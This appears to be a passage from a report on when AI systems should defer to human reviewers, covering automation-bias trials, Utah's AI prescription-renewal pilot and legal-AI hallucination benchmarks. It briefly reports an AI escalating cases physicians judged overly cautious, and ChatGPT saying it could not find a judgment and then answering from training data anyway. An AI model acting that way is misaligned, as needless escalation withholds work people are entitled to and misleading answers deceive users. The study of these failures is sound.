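Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) later found a danger in withholding only part of the model's output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, they asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition required its own treatment. The AI was a conventional prediction model, not a language model.

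Clinicians first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the second group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the predictions the researchers chose to withhold from the second group. The standard was physicians' reviews of the patients' records.

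| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present, but they may still have taken it to mean that the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the missing one. Compared with working without AI, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points higher among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

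Jabbour and colleagues point out that most evaluations of deferral assume people decide deferred cases as they would without AI. But if a chatbot's draft listed two drug interactions and deferred on a possible third, a pharmacist might take the missing answer to mean "no interaction". A form that requires the pharmacist to enter an answer for the third would reduce that risk.

### Guided deferral

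A system can also pass the model's reasoning to the person along with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this guided deferral. Their system uses reports of spinal MRI scans to predict whether each report describes a particular kind of narrowing at a particular level of the spine. A language model with 13 billion parameters writes the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. A probe on the model's activations gives a second probability. The system averages the two to make its prediction, and defers the cases where the probe's probability is closest to 50%.

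In the pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Each participant answered first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then keep or change their answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong. They had to form their own view before seeing the guidance, which may explain why it didn't mislead them as the guesses misled participants in the Serengeti experiment. But the pilot can't show that the model's reasons helped, because it had no group that was told only that the model disagreed, or that got a second look without the reasons. The design also can't correct an error that the person and the model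 share, since guidance appears only when they disagree.

The person can also be shown the model's top two answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by about 10 points overall. The gain was 17.4 points on the 46 questions where the model's first choice was right, and 5.3 points on the other 76, which could have been chance. When people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, the benefit didn't depend in the same way on whether the model was right.

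Citations make it easier to check a draft but can make a wrong one more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin disease questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and decided whether to revise their own. Their accuracy, measured against the benchmark's answer key, rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to correct ones and 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

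Most of the right answers that physicians abandoned came from cases where a source seemed to support the model's mistake. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the difference.

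### Automation bias among professionals

Expertise does not protect people from automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

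Randomized trials have since found the same problem with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

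Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. Participants didn't have to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

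Showing people more of the model's reasoning may not protect them from being misled by a biased response. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from the model, and showing them its reasoning did not reduce the effect.

A warning about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95%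 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light because it tested them together. The light could also be green for a wrong answer if the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

A reviewer who resists bad advice may still add little to a strong model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial from the same year in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians in neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone. An operator therefore has to measure whether human review improves answers on the cases the model defers, rather than assume that it does.

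### Which cases to review first

Reviewers with limited time may do more good by skipping some of the riskiest cases. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

review value = chance of error × chance that a reviewer can fix it × harm / cost of review.

Suppose one dosing draft has a 60% chance of being wrong, but the pharmacist could fix an error in it only 10% of the time because the patient's records are missing. Another has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the pharmacist could fix an error in it 90% of the time by checking a table. Review then has a 6% chance of correcting an error in the first draft and a 27% chance in the second. If errors in either draft would do equal harm and both drafts take the same effort to review, the pharmacist should review the second one first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

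Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They made half of the answers wrong by inserting errors. A reviewer could check only 144 answers, selected by either risk or review value. With both rankings, almost all the selected answers were wrong. But only about 43 of the wrong answers chosen by risk were fixable, compared with 102 of those chosen by review value. Ranking by risk left 88% of all wrong answers unfixed, while ranking by review value left 72%.

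No people took part in the test. Software decided which errors were fixable, and the researchers assigned fixability and harm values to each type of error. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. The test gave no credit for blocking a wrong answer that the reviewer couldn't correct. A pharmacist who stops a dangerous dose prevents harm even without knowing the right dose, so a pharmacy should count the chance of catching an error as well as the chance of fixing it.

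### Trying a larger model first

An operator can also save reviewers' time by sending doubtful questions to a stronger model before a person, an arrangement known as a cascade. In the version by Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, a small model answers first. If its confidence is too low, a larger model answers instead. A question goes to a person when the estimate of either model's confidence is itself too uncertain. The system adjusts its thresholds to minimize

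loss = P(wrong answer given) + λ₁ × computing cost + λ₂ × P(deferred to a person).

In the experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could defer to an 8-billion-parameter one, which could defer to a person. On three of four question sets, this cascade had a lower total loss over 1,000 questions than either model backed only by a person. On US medical exam questions the advantage was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor. The later conference paper, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, adds a fifth question set and reports higher accuracy at lower cost in most cases.

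In the experiments, the benchmarks' answer keys stood in for the person, so deferred questions always got the right answer. λ₂ was set to 0.1, which makes a deferral a tenth as bad as an error. If the person were wrong on 20% of deferred questions, the average penalty for a deferral would be 0.3 (0.1 + 0.2), and the threshold under Chow's rule would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. A cascade that kept the 0.9 threshold would send people many questions that it should answer itself. A person at the end of a cascade may also make more mistakes than one who sees every doubtful question, because the larger model has already answered the easier ones.

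### How reviewers' mistakes change later thresholds

When a system learns from reviews, a reviewer's mistake affects later patients as well as the current one. In the earlier example, the pharmacy deferred 200 questions in a week and 80 of the drafts were wrong, an accuracy of 60%. Suppose tired pharmacists approve 20 of the 80 wrong drafts. The records then show 60 errors and an accuracy of 70%. If the system answers on its own when recorded accuracy is above 65%, it stops deferring such questions and no longer gets the reviews that could correct its estimate.

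Because of automation bias, a reviewer who sees the model's draft first is more likely to approve a wrong draft than to reject a right one. Unlike random slips, these wrongful approvals loosen the threshold for answering. Fatigue may make them more common as a shift goes on.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose one pharmacist counts a missing alcohol warning as an error and marks 30% of drafts wrong, while another ignores it and marks 10% wrong. The measured accuracy is then 70% or 90% depending on who is on duty, so the threshold changes with the staff schedule. The pharmacy can reduce the disagreement by writing down what counts as an error and having both pharmacists mark some of the same drafts. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the sources for most questions and used the majority view.

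For audit samples, pharmacists should write their own answer before they see the draft, because an auditor with the same bias would miss the same errors. The pharmacy can also measure the bias by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, as the trials did, while making sure that none reaches a patient. If pharmacists approve a quarter of these drafts, the true number of errors is probably about 60 / 0.75 = 80, rather than the 60 on record.

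### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and disregard or override that output. The article sets no maximum for the share of errors that a reviewer may miss.

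These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the requirements that the Commission proposed to postpone. The amendments are now law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

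A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning on the screen or a training course. The physicians in Pakistan had taken such a course and still scored much lower when the advice was wrong. Testing reviewers on cases with known errors would give a provider better evidence of whether its human oversight works.

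## Healthcare: thresholds, reviewers and a prescribing pilot

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system recommend renewals of prescriptions that patients already have. Its developer is Doctronic, a New York company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. For now, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The state plans to reduce these checks in stages if the system performs well, so physicians' verdicts will help determine when it may act alone.

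### What the system may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, this is the final version, which the parties signed in October 2025. It waives some of Utah's licensing rules for 12 months so that the system can authorize prescription renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

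The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the same memo proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before they renew apixaban or rivaroxaban, two blood thinners on the list.

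A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system recommends one.

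### What triggers escalation

The system has to pass a case to a physician licensed in Utah when:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the information conflicts
- the case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex
- the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but gives no figures, so an outsider can't tell how certain the system has to be.

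The system sometimes abstains instead of deferring. If it can't identify the patient or read the label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support, and no physician takes over the request.

In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a prescription for a normally eligible drug, and the system transferred the request to a video chat with a doctor. The reporter had recently refilled the prescription and declined another.

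### Three stages of review

The signed agreement sets out three stages:

| Stage | Cases covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Reports differ on whether the first 250 are patients or renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts patients, while Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* give 250 renewals for each class of drug. The agreement as signed counts 250 patients across all drugs. The state later changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so that each group of medicines now moves to stage two separately, after 250 prescriptions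 in that group and with the Office's approval.

The change makes the test much stricter. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might have included 100 with high blood pressure and two on blood thinners, and success with the first group would have moved blood thinners to stage two as well. The drug list uses at least nine classes. If the rule uses these classes, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all of them reach stage two. A class can still include drugs with very different risks. Low-dose aspirin and apixaban are in the same class, so a good record on aspirin could move apixaban to stage two.

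After 250 reviews without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or about 120 wrong renewals in 10,000. Another 1,000 reviews without an error would lower that limit to about 0.24%, but in stage two a physician may find a mistake only after the patient has taken the drug.

Stage three relies on an audit sample. If the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians will check 50 to 100 of them. If 1% of renewals are wrong, a month's sample has a 39% to 63% chance of including at least one wrong renewal.

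The Office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The Office can also change the terms, in consultation with the state's licensing division. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, whose members are physicians and physician assistants, can only advise.

### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

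When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the decision appropriate. The table converts these results to cases per 1,000 requests, assuming that physicians judged every escalation:

| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 655 | 65.5% |
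| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 43 | 4.3% |
| Renewal recommended, neither physician agreed | 22 | 2.2% |
| Escalated, physician thought it appropriate | 193 | 19.3% |
| Escalated, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 | 8.7% |

The first physician contested about 6.5% of all requests, and another 8.7% were unnecessary escalations. The physician had asked for more information in the contested cases, such as a laboratory test, so those renewals were not necessarily dangerous.

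A looser rule could save at most the 8.7%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But releasing escalated cases at random would skip more than two justified checks for every unnecessary one. A looser rule would help only if the system could distinguish unnecessary escalations from justified ones, for example because the unnecessary ones were closer to its limits.

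A stricter rule could catch some of the 6.5%, but if it chose the extra renewals at random, physicians would review about ten uncontested renewals for each contested one. By Chow's rule, a renewal with a 9% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing if the harm from an error is more than 11 times the burden of a review. If only the cases that both physicians rejected count as errors, the chance falls to 3% and the harm must be more than 33 times the burden. An error with a blood thinner could easily be that harmful, but an error with an allergy tablet might not be, so a single rule for the whole list would suit neither drug.

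These results also rule out the best case, in which 250 reviews turn up no errors. If both physicians rejected 8 of 250 renewals, or about 3%, the true rate could be nearly 6%.

### Why agreement may overstate accuracy

Doctronic's own physicians gave the verdicts, and the sample was small. The physicians were checking a recommendation the system had already made, which creates a risk of automation bias.

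The second review could only improve the result, because the second physician looked at the 9% of renewals the first had contested but not at the 91% the first had approved. Any mistakes the first physician missed therefore still count as successes. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician who didn't know the first one's verdict.

Physicians also judged the renewals using the information the system had gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear, and doesn't know that their kidney function has declined. Surescripts has no laboratory results, so both the system and the reviewer may approve the renewal. Comparing their decisions can't reveal an error when both lack the information needed to detect it.

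Physicians also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If so, even a perfect system would fall well short of 100% agreement. The harm each disagreement could have caused would be more informative than the agreement rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that Doctronic had rated its disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Office has since started an independent review.

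In an earlier study by Doctronic, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 cases. Two of the study's authors are the company's founders. The cases came from urgent care, where patients describe new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether the system can judge if a drug that someone has taken for years is still suitable.

### Objections and replies

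On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a clinician must reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that the system asks about the same matters, that patients must still see a physician regularly, and that a physician reviews every renewal. The last point is a good reason not to suspend stage one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later stages, when patients will get renewals that no physician has checked.

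Other clinicians doubt that the system can notice what they would. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. An objection in Drug Topics (2026) is that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's system can't.

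Oskowitz takes the opposite view. According to Becker's Hospital Review, he said the system performs more checks than a typical doctor's visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The May results can't support that comparison, because the evaluation used physicians' judgements as the standard and did not measure patient outcomes.

The state's memo partly agrees with the critics, acknowledging that missing health records matter most in the treatment of long-term conditions, which is what the pilot covers. But it also notes that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some drugs without full records, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit.

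The memo also includes the harm from missed medication, which it links to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Harm from waiting is a reason to accept less certainty, as in the version of Chow's rule that includes delay. How much less depends on how many patients would otherwise go without their drugs. In the spring, the Office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

Who pays for a mistake also affects how cautious a company will be. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. If a review costs $5, a company that expects to pay $200 for an error would want a threshold of 0.975, while a patient facing $50,000 of harm would want 0.9999.

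The Office's FAQ says that agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. The prices reported in January make this doubtful. Doctronic charged $4 for each renewal and gave ineligible patients a code for a free video visit, which normally cost $39.

### How clinicians changed the deferral rule

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards named specific drugs that worried them, and the state changed some of the rules in response. It removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

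For drugs that stayed on the list, the May memo proposed new grounds for escalation:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Escalate if the patient reports bleeding, certain neurological symptoms, a new interacting drug or an invasive procedure; physician visit at about day 90 |
| Prednisone, long-term use | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

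These changes drew on experts' knowledge of the drugs, and a rule based on such knowledge can cover a danger that has not yet appeared in the reviews. Verdicts on individual cases, by contrast, can show how often a rule sends physicians cases they didn't need to see.

The May results give a single set of rates, so they can't show whether any change to the rule improved it. To find out, Doctronic could apply the old and new rules to the same incoming requests while physicians still review everything. Physicians who didn't know either rule's decision would judge each request, and the company could count the errors and unnecessary escalations under each rule. This would be much harder in stage three, when physicians will see only a sample of renewals.

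### The pilot in late 2026

Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in stage one. In October, Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) said that a physician still had to approve every recommendation.

The agreement's first term ended that month. The Office had to make a new decision for it to continue, and had not recorded one in its FAQ as of late October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs.

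In October, Utah announced three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One of the companies involved, Nolla Health, met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

### The certainty required for other clinical tasks

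Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Two other Utah pilots have one:

| Pilot | Task | Agreement required to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Over 98% in the first 250 requests, over 99% in the next 1,000 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnosing acne and prescribing creams and gels | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

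The figures for Legion come from a Utah Department of Commerce summary, and those for Nolla come from *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires referring the patient to a physician.

Doctronic's 91% would miss both Nolla's 95% threshold and Legion's 98%. Its 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it, would meet Nolla's threshold but not Legion's. A pass mark is therefore hard to interpret unless the agreement also specifies whose verdict counts.

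The lower pass mark for acne fits the lesser harm a mistake would do, since the most likely side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling. According to its FAQ, the Office requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. But the pass marks are averages over many cases, so they don't set how confident the system must be about each patient.

The samples are also too small to show that the true rate meets the pass mark. Legion can pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, but its true disagreement rate could then be as high as 3.6%. HealthDay reports that Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients. If each patient has one prescription, Nolla could pass with five disagreements, although its true rate could be as high as 10%.

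Hard stops are even more difficult to test because they are rare. If ten of the 100 patients had one and the system caught all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such cases in wider use.

Triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, depends mostly on hard stops. Legion's system must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a severe side effect. The summary gives no confidence level for this. An unnecessary call to a clinician does little harm compared with a missed emergency, so even a small chance of danger justifies escalation. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes five lawsuits, settled in January 2026, in which families alleged that chatbots had no clinical escalation protocol when minors said they intended to harm themselves.

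Nolla's limit for diagnosis is based on acne severity. The app scores photographs of the patient's face, and a score above 3.5 on a standard scale blocks the prescription or sends the case to a physician. This limit doesn't catch a mild rash that the app confidently mistakes for acne. Jabbour and colleagues' hospital trial also set no confidence threshold for diagnosis, because the researchers chose which predictions to withhold.

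Drafting notes has the loosest requirements of these tasks. Utah's slides for the licensing board list software that writes up a visit from the conversation as one of the benefits "available now", if done well, and give no required accuracy. A doctor can correct a draft before signing it, so the software doesn't need a threshold for acting alone. But if the doctor misses an invented allergy or dose, it can mislead whoever next relies on the record.

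## Law: citations, research tools and document review

Lawyers use language models for tasks that call for very different levels of certainty. A model may cite a case that doesn't exist, misstate a real case's holding (what the court decided on a point of law), or overlook a relevant document when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over its files. Under Chow's rule, the threshold for each task depends on what a check costs and what a mistake costs:

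| Mistake | Check | Cost of the check | Cost of the mistake | Check if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look it up in a database | $2 | $3,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Misstated holding | Read the decision | $50 | $3,000 | 1 in 60 |
| Overlooked document | Read the document | $1 | $100 | 1 in 100 |

The $3,000 is the median amount in US cases where a court made a lawyer pay over hallucinated material, according to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells US legal data. The other figures are illustrative. A misstated holding can also lose the client's case, which would justify more checking than the table suggests.

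No available confidence score can meet the strict threshold needed for invented cases, but checking a citation is so quick that a lawyer can look up every one. Mistakes also add up within a document. If each of a brief's 20 citations independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the brief has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a risk of about 0.05% per citation.

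### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

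Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but the evidence on models is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.1. Lawyers may also have become more careful.

The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain false citations that courts missed. Among those caught, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US cases and lawyers for 587, by Vaquill AI's count in October. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people representing themselves may describe their problem in the wrong legal terms, and that a model may then build its answer on their mistake. They also have no lawyer to whom a chatbot could pass a doubtful question, so it can only answer or abstain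 unless someone connects it to a legal aid service.

Checking that a cited authority exists would not catch all of these errors. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 cases listed in mid-October, the authority was real but didn't support the claim.

### Real cases with the wrong holding

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes how such errors can remain after hours of work. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing his client's sentence. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and the lawyer spent six hours adding to the draft brief it produced. He repeated the process for a second brief.

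The cited authorities were real, but three quotations did not appear in them. The first brief also said that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The judges had become suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs, a delay that the $3,000 figure does not include.

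*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a test that would count these errors by checking whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and in that kind of proceeding. Each mark in a calibration set would then take a lot of work, because the reviewer would have to read the case and find out whether a later court had overruled it.

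### Tests of commercial research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar standard to three commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before they answer. The researchers asked 202 legal questions in spring 2024, and legal experts scored the responses by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or its source did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without sources.

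| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 41% | About 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | About 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | About 45% | Nearly half |

Ask Practical Law AI gave the fewest complete answers, but those answers were no more reliable than Westlaw's. Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to the small library it searched, which held only articles by the vendor's own lawyers. Gaps in the library are a poor guide to which answers will be wrong, so declining more often did not make its answers more reliable.

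Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and omitted those to overruled cases. If so, a feature meant to prevent bad citations removed the information lawyers needed to check the claim.

A fourth expert rescored 48 answers without seeing the original marks and agreed on 85.4% of them. Because the experts disagreed on about one answer in seven, a single lawyer's marks would be a weak basis for certifying that errors stay within a 5% limit.

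These products have changed since 2024, and newer tests use different questions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that compare laws across US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The answer key was based on a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis's tool missed 71% of the provisions in the key.

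The answer key had gaps. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, at first scored 83%. The researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes and found that many were omissions by the government's lawyers, which raised its score to 92%. An operator who chose a threshold with the uncorrected key would have made STARA defer more often than necessary. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so those tools' scores may also be too low.

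Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI tools with lawyers working without AI on 200 legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT and three specialist legal products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers may have scored lower partly because their answers were shorter and could leave out points the graders expected. They still did better on four of the ten types of question, so whether deferring to a lawyer helps depends on the type of question.

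The tools rarely reported that they lacked the sources to answer. ChatGPT and Midpage did so eight times each, and Alexi twice. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a judgment, then answered from its training data anyway. The graders could give these answers partial credit, which rewards the kind of guess that is most dangerous in a court filing.

Newer general models still make many mistakes on legal questions. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026, updated in October) with 75.44% on 262 expert-written questions.

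### Abstaining when no case fits

These tests measure the quality of the answers, not whether a tool declines the right questions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys the research on legal AI and finds four kinds of study, none of which covers calibrated abstention. They examine hallucination in general models, errors in commercial tools, professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and citation checking.

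Demir tested language models on 5,314 questions. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, along with five possible holdings. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was a sixth option, "none of these". The answer key came from what the citing court had written, and no lawyers reviewed the models' answers.

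Six of the models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows two of each:

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
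| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev was the most cautious but declined a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. It gives probabilities, though, so a law firm could choose a different threshold for answering.

Demir also combined two models, accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed and otherwise sending the question to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while unnecessary reviews, in which the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Combining the models is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. The true threshold is somewhat higher because this calculation ignores the time spent on necessary reviews.

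Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person. The $3,000 penalty and $50 check used earlier give a ratio of 60, which would justify sending even more questions to a person.

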